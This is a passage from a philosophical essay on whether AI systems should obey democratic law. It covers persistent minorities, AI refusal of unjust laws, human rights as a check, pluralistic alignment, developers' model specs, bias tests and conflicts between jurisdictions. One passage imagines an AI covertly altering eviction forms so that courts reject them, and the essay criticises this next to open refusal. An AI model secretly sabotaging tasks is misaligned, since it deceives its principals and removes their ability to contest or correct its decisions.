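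Waldron accepts that his defence of legislatures may not hold in such cases. In 1938 the US Supreme Court suggested that prejudice against "discrete and insular minorities" can disable the political processes that normally protect people. The constitutional scholar John Hart Ely developed this idea in *Democracy and Distrust* (1980). According to Waldron, Ely thought courts should protect such groups' rights and also repair the political system so that it represents them. Waldron considers a group insular if it shares too few interests with others to form coalitions, as the 20 voters would be if the other 80 never needed them.

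Waldron treats these cases as exceptions because he assumes that most people take one another's rights seriously. *In Defense of Judicial Review*, a 2010 conference paper, challenges that assumption with evidence from public opinion research that Americans are ambivalent in their commitment to individual rights. If that is right, these cases could be common.

A minority can also keep losing without any prejudice. Christiano's clearest examples are some indigenous groups, whose ideas of justice differ from those of a majority that is sincerely trying to be just. He adds that such a group suffers injustice when its interests are satisfied below some threshold, and that the legislature's authority is then weaker. Ten asks why the same threshold shouldn't protect migrants, or criminals who receive excessive sentences because legislators believe popular myths about punishment. These people may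 suffer more than a persistent minority does.

Permanent minorities can't be the only people with this complaint, and Estlund's approach helps explain why. A majority that knows little about a group and never needs its votes may do worse than chance on matters that affect that group, whether its members are indigenous, foreign or in prison. But someone has to judge when the majority has done so badly that its law no longer binds, and people will disagree about that too.

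### Principles that people with different moral views could accept

The philosopher Iason Gabriel, one of Kolt's co-authors, considered a similar problem for AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He argued that developers should look for fair principles that people could endorse despite their different moral beliefs. If developers instead looked for the true moral theory and built it into their systems, in his view, most people would live with a theory they reject.

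Gabriel discussed three ways to find principles for AI to follow. One is to look for principles that people already accept for different reasons, as a Catholic and an atheist may both oppose torture. He thought human rights might be an example. Another is John Rawls's veil of ignorance, which asks what principles people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society. The third is to combine people's actual views by voting or some other rule from social choice theory.

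The veil of ignorance is the most useful of these for a minority that always loses. Someone who might turn out to be one of the 20 voters has a strong reason to want a guaranteed minimum, which the 80 would not need to grant. But a developer who uses the veil has to imagine what people would choose, so the result depends heavily on the developer.

Estlund's criticism of Waldron also creates a difficulty for Gabriel. If any sincere objection can defeat a principle, no principle will survive, because every principle, including majority rule, has sincere objectors. If only reasonable objections count, someone has to decide which ones are reasonable. An AI company that made this decision could dismiss its critics by calling them unreasonable.

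Law avoids part of this difficulty because people who disagree about a tax may still agree that the legislature should set it. To that extent, Nay's proposal serves Gabriel's aim.

### Does an AI have a reason to defer?

On Waldron's account, a citizen who loses a vote should accept the result partly because the procedure counted her vote. An AI system has no vote, so it can't owe obedience for that reason. But the people who build and use it do have duties to their fellow citizens. If a company's system ignores a law the company dislikes, the company has given its own opinion more weight than everyone else's votes.

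A company would also find the citizen's questions harder to answer than a legislature would. She could ask why a few hundred employees should decide which laws apply to her. Supreme Court justices can reply that an elected president nominated them and elected senators confirmed them, though Waldron calls even that reply "staggeringly inadequate" beside the credentials of legislators. A company's employees have no such reply. Showing that the system reasons very well about ethics would not help, since people can doubt a model's moral expertise just as they can doubt a judge's.

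There is a good case for building AI systems that normally obey democratic law, even when it doesn't match public opinion. The case for systems that *always* obey is much weaker, because a citizen who loses a vote can protest, campaign for repeal and, if the law is bad enough, break it.

The US Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 required people in free states to help capture people who had escaped slavery. Many refused, some hid fugitives, and juries sometimes would not convict rescuers. If AI systems that obeyed the law had sold the train tickets and rented out the rooms, fewer people would have reached safety. For reasons like this, Kolt and colleagues describe the "resistibility" of law as "a feature, not a bug".

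They also note that legislators write most laws expecting them to be only partly enforced. For example, a town may set a speed limit of 30 miles an hour knowing that police will ignore a driver who is rushing someone to hospital. A car that can never exceed 30 holds its driver to a stricter rule than the town wanted. Some of this leniency is already part of the law, which may excuse a person who breaks a rule to prevent a greater harm. A system that understood the law well could use such exceptions without disobeying, but it couldn't use them to resist a law that legislators fully intend to enforce.

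### A system that chooses which laws to obey

One alternative is to let the system refuse to carry out unjust laws. Kolt and colleagues warn that this could make the law less certain and less equally applied, and eventually erode the rule of law. Prosecutors already apply the law selectively when they choose which offences to pursue, but an AI system could do so on a much larger scale.

Suppose 1,000 clerks process evictions under a harsh new law, and 50 of them refuse. Some tenants gain time and newspapers report the refusals, but the law mostly takes effect. If copies of one model did all the clerks' work, a single decision by its developer could stop every eviction or let them all proceed, which would give the developer something close to a veto over the legislature.

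A respectable argument supports extra vetoes when rights are at risk. Fallon (2008), in *The Core of an Uneasy Case for Judicial Review*, replies to Waldron that courts needn't be better than legislatures at defining rights, as long as both can block a law that might reasonably be thought to violate them. If a legislature passes 20 laws that violate rights and a court blocks half, 10 remain, and an AI that blocked half of those would leave 5.

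But each veto also blocks some good laws. Waldron notes that American courts struck down about 170 labour statutes between 1880 and 1935, many of them in the name of rights. Courts publish their reasons, and citizens can overrule them by amending the constitution. A company might not publish its reasons or give citizens a way to overrule it. Its veto also wouldn't necessarily favour the weak. Waldron observes that judges protect an unpopular minority only if they have more sympathy for it than the public does, and the same is true of developers.

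How a system refuses therefore matters. People who practise civil disobedience usually act openly and accept the punishment, and Christiano says many regard this as a sign of good faith. An AI can't accept punishment in any meaningful sense, but it can say openly that it won't help and leave the matter to a human official. If it instead altered the eviction forms so that courts would reject them, the legislature and the landlord would have no decision to contest. An open refusal leaves them free to proceed, although this helps them little if nobody else can do the work.

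### Where to draw the line

Kolt and colleagues write that a robustly aligned system will not comply with laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. They are much less certain about laws that aren't openly immoral but reflect or deepen existing inequalities, and they worry that AI systems could magnify the biases in such laws.

They give two examples without resolving either. One is a tax law that harms most of the population but that nobody has challenged in court. The other is a tax law that mainly harms a minority with too little political power to change it. Under Waldron's argument, the first law probably still has authority if elections work reasonably well, because most people could vote out the legislators behind it. The second law's authority is more doubtful if prejudice keeps the minority from finding allies.

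If an AI refused to prepare the minority's tax returns, the taxpayers would face the penalties, so refusing could harm people the law already treats badly. The AI would help them more by preparing the returns, finding every exemption and explaining how to challenge the tax. Refusal makes more sense when someone asks the AI to act against the minority, for example by choosing its members for special audits.

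Whether a law has authority is therefore a separate question from whether an AI should refuse to apply it. A law that has lost its authority may still be worth following for practical reasons, as Ten notes in his account of Christiano. Disobedience can weaken a legal system that mostly does good, and it can expose people to punishment for the AI's decision.

### Human rights as a check

To avoid leaving these decisions to developers, Kolt and colleagues suggest aligning AI systems with universal human rights in international law, even where domestic law violates them. A developer could then point to a published standard when a system refused an order. The suggestion also fits Gabriel's search for principles that people accept for different reasons.

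One objection is that many of the people the standard covers had no part in writing it. When the United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, by 48 votes to none with eight abstentions, colonial powers still ruled most of Africa. However, the drafters included delegates from China, Lebanon, Chile and India, and the Indian delegate, Hansa Mehta, had "all men" changed to "all human beings". Many former colonies had also joined the UN by 1966, when it adopted the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a binding treaty that more than 170 countries have since ratified.

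Governments decide whether to ratify treaties, though, and some of them have never held a free election. Some governments also haven't ratified. China signed the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1998 but has not ratified it, and the United States is the only UN member that hasn't ratified the Convention on the Rights of the Child. An AI system that enforced the convention in the United States would be imposing a treaty that the elected Senate has not approved. But the convention protects children, who can't vote for senators, so the Senate's inaction is weak evidence that children would reject it.

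Treaties also name rights without settling what they require. Waldron thinks national bills of rights do the same, giving people a place to argue about rights without ending the argument. For instance, the covenant protects the "inherent right to life", and both sides of the abortion debate appeal to such a right. It also requires governments to ban some forms of hate speech, but the United States ratified it with a reservation because the American constitution protects much of that speech. A developer who put the covenant first would be overriding American protection of free speech with another version of the same right.

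Human rights treaties also place duties mainly on governments. They may require a state to provide schools and fair trials, but it is unclear what they require of an AI system that books travel or drafts contracts. Working out how the duties apply to such a system again depends on the developer's judgement.

These objections are much less serious if human rights are used only to justify refusal in extreme cases. The covenant lists some rights that governments may not suspend even in an emergency, including freedom from torture and slavery. A developer could have its systems refuse to help violate those rights, whatever domestic law required. Kolt and colleagues already favour refusal in such cases, so the covenant would change few decisions, but it would give the refusals a public basis outside the company. It would help far less with their two tax laws, because governments can ratify every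 human rights treaty and still disagree about who should pay.

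## What should an AI do where the public stays divided?

Human rights treaties leave many moral questions, including assisted dying, to national governments. Swiss law allows assisting a suicide if the helper has no selfish motive. In England, assisting a suicide is a crime, although polls have long found that most people would let doctors help terminally ill patients who ask to die. In June 2025, the House of Commons voted for a bill to allow this, but only by 314 to 291.

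### Six ways to answer one question

Suppose assisted dying is illegal in a country where 65% of adults want to legalise it and 35% don't. Ruth, who is disabled, opposes legalisation because she fears that people like her would feel pressure to die. She and her neighbours ask the same chatbot whether the law should change.

| Design | Who gains | Who loses | What Ruth could object |
|---|---|---|---|
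| Follow the majority | Supporters | Opponents | Being outnumbered doesn't make her wrong |
| Follow the law of the place | Opponents, while the ban lasts | Supporters who want to change the law | The answer would reverse if the law did, though her reasons would be the same |
| Present the main positions | People who are still undecided | People who want advice, and those whose view the developer leaves out | A supporter's summary of her argument may weaken it |
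| Answer in proportion to opinion | Large groups | Small groups | Disabled opponents are few, so their argument gets a sentence |
| Adapt to the user | People who want support for their view | People who would have learned from a challenge | Her neighbours never hear her reasons |
| Decline to take a side, and stop there | The developer, who avoids a controversy | People who need information | Silence helps whichever side is already winning |

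The first two designs give opposite answers here, though a developer could call either one democratic. A chatbot that follows the majority may enlarge it by repeating its view to millions of people, and the next poll will then partly measure the chatbot's influence. Following the law confuses what is legal with what should be. A chatbot built this way would have told Britons in 1960 that hanging murderers was right, and in 1970 that it was wrong.

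If 65% of the public says "yes" and the rest say "no", a system can reflect that split by giving each side a matching share of one answer, or by telling 65% of users "yes" and the rest "no". With the second method, two people who ask the same question get the same answer only 54.5% of the time (0.65² + 0.35²). Ruth's view at least reaches about a third of users, but users who see only one answer can't tell that it was chosen at random.

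For a question like this one, presenting the main positions seems the best default. It shows Ruth and her neighbours each other's reasons, and it can include the current law and public opinion as facts. It works less well for someone who needs help making a decision. The developer also still chooses which positions to include.

### Three forms of pluralism

In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), Taylor Sorensen and colleagues defined three ways for a model to serve people who disagree. Overton pluralism means presenting the range of reasonable answers. (The Overton window is the range of positions people find acceptable in public debate.) Steerable pluralism means answering faithfully from a specified perspective, such as a Catholic doctor's. Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as people in some population give it.

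*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) expresses the distributional form as

P_M(*y* | *x*, *g*) ≈ P_H(*y* | *x*, *g*).

Here *x* is the question, *y* is an answer and *g* is the group whose opinion the model should match. The left side is how often the model gives the answer, and the right side is how often people in the group do. Choosing *g* means deciding whose opinions count, which matters because all adults, disabled adults and doctors may answer differently. The right side is an estimate. A random survey of 1,000 adults that finds 65% support has a margin of error of about 3 points, but if 50 of those adults are disabled, the margin for that group is about 13 points.

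Each form of pluralism needs different evidence. For Overton pluralism, someone has to check that the views in an answer are relevant and defensible, however few people hold them. For steerable pluralism, someone has to check that both the answer and the reasons for it fit the requested perspective. If a model's answer switches from "yes" to "no" when it is asked to speak as a Catholic doctor, but the reason given is the price of the drugs, the answer does not represent the doctor.

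*Whose Alignment?* (2026) tested models on organisations' decisions. In one domain, the models reached the right output about equally often but differed greatly in how well their decision process matched the organisation's. A developer who checks only the outputs could therefore miss which values a model is applying.

### How well models achieve them

Sorensen and colleagues found signs that preference training makes models worse at distributional pluralism, as the models they tested tended to match the spread of human answers better before this training than after it. The arithmetic of reward models may explain why. Suppose a model says "yes" 65% of the time, and raters who are split 65 to 35 always choose the answer they agree with. The reward model then scores "yes" about 0.62 higher than "no". If the developer trains towards high scores with the strength used in the earlier example (*k*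 = 10), the odds of a "yes" rise from about 2 to 1 to about 900 to 1. The model then almost never gives the minority's answer, even though every rater answered honestly.

Few researchers have tried to reverse this. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) describes a 2024 attempt by Feng and colleagues that uses a separate model to simulate each community and another to combine their outputs. The combining model weights each community by its share of the population, such as the shares of Democrats and Republicans in the United States. This relies on each model representing its community well, a strong assumption that is hard to test. If the model of disabled people reproduces what others think disabled people believe, giving it the correct weight won't help Ruth.

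Running several models for every question also takes more computation than running one. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains a single small model to present a range of views, without the extra model that Feng and colleagues use to merge the outputs. However, the range of views then depends on the training examples, so a view missing from them will probably be missing from the answers too.

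Existing chatbots do not cover the range of public views well by default. Poole-Dayan and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (2025), asked 1,209 Americans whether answers from eight models represented their views on 60 questions. The models' average scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.41, where 1 means that an answer covers every distinct viewpoint.

Steering a model toward the views of one user or group needs much less data. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), personalised reward models and similar methods can do this from very little context. This helps someone who wants to hear the best case for an unfamiliar view, but it also makes it easy to tell every user that they are right.

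### What developers and the US government require

OpenAI combines the Overton and steerable forms. Its Model Spec makes objectivity the default but lets users and developers ask for a particular perspective. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a summary of an earlier version by the blogger thezvi, lists objectivity as a user-level rule. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), people can override such a rule only by asking explicitly, whereas context alone can override a weaker guideline. For example, a request to talk like a realistic pirate lifts the guideline against swearing.

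OpenAI kept objectivity as the default when it revised the Spec on 29 October 2026. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the model should not take a side merely because it thinks the user would like to hear that side. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (thezvi) quotes an example in which a user who once said they were a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision on federal agencies. A good answer explains the decision and gives the arguments of its supporters and critics, rather than silently adopting a Democratic slant.

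thezvi complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach the model little about hard cases. Assisted dying is a hard case for another of the revision's additions, a default of following relevant social norms, which Infobae also describes in *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). Zurich and London have different norms about helping someone die, and so do many families. OpenAI also concedes, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, that its current models do not fully reflect the revised Spec.

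Anthropic's constitution for Claude, rewritten in January 2026, compares the model's position to that of a judge, a mediator or a civil servant. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions, use neutral terms and not volunteer opinions on divisive issues. If a user asks for its view, it can decline to share it while acknowledging that it has one. Anthropic limits this reticence to questions on which informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is unclear. Where the evidence is clear, Anthropic wants Claude to state the facts even if they are unwelcome. Businesses that build on Claude can change some of these defaults, so a campaign group could run a version that argues its case.

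A July 2025 US executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires language models bought by federal agencies to be truthful and "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Companies can meet the disclosure part of this rule by publishing the model's system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a conversation), specifications or test results. In December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance telling agencies to write the principles into contracts and to collect documents such as usage policies and descriptions of the model.

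The order covers only what the government buys, but a company that sells one model to everyone has a reason to build it to the government's standard. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of an ideological dogma. A company trying to comply therefore has to consider what this government regards as neutral, and a later government could name a different dogma.

### Measuring even-handedness

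In November 2025 Anthropic published a test of 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair requests the same thing from opposite political sides, such as an essay for a policy and an essay against it. A model counts as even-handed on a pair if it gives both requests equally thorough and willing help. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the responses of several models, all now out of date. It rated itself even-handed on 94% of pairs, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on 97%, xAI's Grok 4 on 96%, OpenAI's GPT-5 on 89% and Meta's Llama 4 on 66%.

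An AI can be even-handed without presenting both sides in every answer. If Ruth asked for an essay against assisted dying and her neighbour asked for one in favour, two equally good essays would earn full marks for even-handedness, even if neither mentioned the other side. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned opposing arguments in only 28% of its answers.

A month earlier, OpenAI had published a different test with about 500 prompts on 100 topics. *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, a news article about the test, points out that OpenAI never defines bias. According to the article, the test mainly penalises a model for expressing its own political opinions, amplifying a user's emotional language or covering a contested topic from one side. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower on bias than their predecessors. It also estimated that fewer than 0.01%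 of ChatGPT's answers to real users showed signs of political bias. But most conversations with ChatGPT have nothing to do with politics. If one answer in a hundred were political, up to 1% of those political answers could show signs of bias.

Both companies chose the definition, wrote the prompts and used their own models as judges. In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) instead had more than 10,000 Americans judge answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, people perceived nearly all the models' answers as leaning left, and many Democrats agreed with Republicans about this. Asking a model to be neutral reduced the perceived slant.

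People's perceptions are the right measure of whether they will trust a chatbot, but a doubtful measure of its bias, because an accurate answer will look slanted to one side if the evidence favours the other. Surveys measure bias no better, since a model that declines to give opinions can look unrepresentative, as in Collective Constitutional AI. A developer has to decide what even-handed means before choosing a test, and a high score on one test is little evidence that a model would do well on the others.

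### Is neutrality a side?

Every attempt to be neutral about assisted dying requires choices that favour someone. Supporters prefer the term "assisted dying", while many opponents say "assisted suicide". The first argument in an answer may carry more weight than the last. A developer must also decide whether "both sides" means supporters and opponents of the bill, or also includes people who would extend it to patients who are not terminally ill. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) concludes that no model can be fully neutral, although developers can approximate neutrality.

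A deeper objection is that balance misrepresents people who think the question is already settled. Someone who believes that helping a person die is murder will see an AI that lists arguments for and against it as presenting murder as an option. A patient in severe pain may feel that the AI is treating their suffering as a debating point. Neither wants the AI to be neutral between right and wrong, and by staying neutral it rejects their shared belief that the question is settled.

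The reply is that neutrality is a value choice that both sides have a reason to accept. A football referee isn't neutral about the rules, yet both teams would choose a referee over an official employed by the other side. Ruth and her neighbour have a similar reason to prefer a neutral chatbot, because they don't know which side a developer would take, and a chatbot that argued for one side would have far more influence than any newspaper columnist. Even imperfect neutrality is worth something, because an answer that gives each side's best argument in words its supporters would accept is fairer than one that gives only one side, even if the order of the arguments still matters.

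This reply is convincing for questions that both sides recognise as open, but it gives no way to tell which questions those are. OpenAI's 2025 versions of the Spec made an exception for fundamental violations of human rights, which the model should plainly call wrong. Almost everyone today would agree that slavery is one, but in 1850 many American voters thought it had two respectable sides. A developer that presents only the positions today's public finds reasonable may leave out a minority view that later turns out to be right, but including every position would give space to cruelty and falsehood. The developer has to draw a line, and the most it can do is publish the line and its reasons so that people can dispute them.

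### Whose law applies?

An AI that acts for people often can't be neutral, because it either takes an action or doesn't. A developer may then reasonably fall back on the law, which at least defines what the system is allowed to do. But the law differs from place to place, and one action can involve several places.

Suppose a woman in London asks an AI system to complete the paperwork for her father's assisted death in Zurich, where he lives. The system's developer is in California and its servers are in Ireland.

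| Connection | Place | Law on assisted dying |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | California | Doctors may prescribe the drugs to terminally ill adults who live in the state |
| Server | Ireland | Helping someone to end their life is a crime |
| User | England | Helping is a crime, even if the death happens abroad |
| Affected person | Switzerland | Helping is legal without a selfish motive |

The location of the server is the weakest reason to apply a country's law. The father has no connection with Ireland, and a company could choose which law applies by renting a building in another country. The developer's location is not much better, because it would extend Californian law to people worldwide who have no vote in California. A company's terms of service often select its home law, but the father never agreed to them. Even the daughter may keep some protections under her own country's law, since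 European rules prevent companies that market to consumers there from using such a clause to remove them.

The law of the place where the effects occur is the best standard for harm to other people. European courts usually apply that law when someone sues over an accident or other wrong. Under this rule, Swiss law, which Swiss voters can change, would decide what protection the father needs. But the daughter could still be prosecuted because her help takes place in England, although English prosecutors seldom charge relatives who act out of compassion. A good system would therefore consider both laws. It could explain the Swiss procedure, warn the daughter about English law, and suggest that her father or his clinic complete the forms.

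Following the strictest law everywhere would be simpler, but it would let England's ban decide what a Swiss resident could do in Switzerland. The rule also becomes unworkable with many countries. If each of 190 countries prohibited five things that no other country did, the system would have to refuse all 950 everywhere. Following the most permissive law is no better as a general rule, because if one country lacked a protection, people in every other country would lose it too.

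Kolt and colleagues also ask who has the authority to choose, which could be legislators, courts, developers or users. If users could choose, they could easily escape laws that protect other people. Courts have centuries of practice in resolving such conflicts, but they usually rule after the event, and a system has to act within seconds. Kolt and colleagues suggest giving systems location data, instructions about which jurisdiction's rules apply and regularly updated databases of local law, then testing how accurately they identify the right jurisdiction. Unless the daughter hides her location, the data can show that she is in London. It can't show where her father lives, so the system may have to ask.

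### Laws that the public did not make

The argument from democratic legitimacy fails where a government doesn't answer to voters. For instance, China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that incites people to subvert state power. Chinese citizens could not vote out the officials who wrote these rules, so the rules are poor evidence of what the public values and do not fairly settle any disagreement.

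The law can still matter because it affects the risks the user faces. Someone in such a country who asks for help with a leaflet criticising the government needs to know that distributing it could lead to prison. Giving this warning protects the user, whereas refusing to help or reporting the request enforces the law for the government. Ordinary traffic laws from the same government still deserve obedience because they protect other drivers.

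Under OpenAI's 2025 Spec, local adaptations in ChatGPT and OpenAI's other consumer products should never override anything stronger than a guideline, "except as it relates to legal compliance". The company promises more transparency when it adapts a model to local laws, particularly where this could affect fundamental human rights. thezvi reports that the 2026 revision left these principles unchanged.

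Under that exception, a government could in principle require a one-sided answer to a political question, although the Spec does not oblige OpenAI to offer its products in every country. If OpenAI stays out of a country, it avoids helping the censors, but people there lose a source of information on every other subject. If it stays and its models openly decline to answer, citing the law, users at least learn that the government is hiding something. A one-sided answer that looks objective is the worst result, because users have no reason to look elsewhere.

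How a developer complies with a law also determines how far that law reaches. If the developer adds a filter for users in one country, people elsewhere can still get a full answer. If it trains the model to repeat the official view, the restriction applies wherever the model is used. A Chinese exile in Toronto who downloads the model would then get answers that comply with Chinese law.
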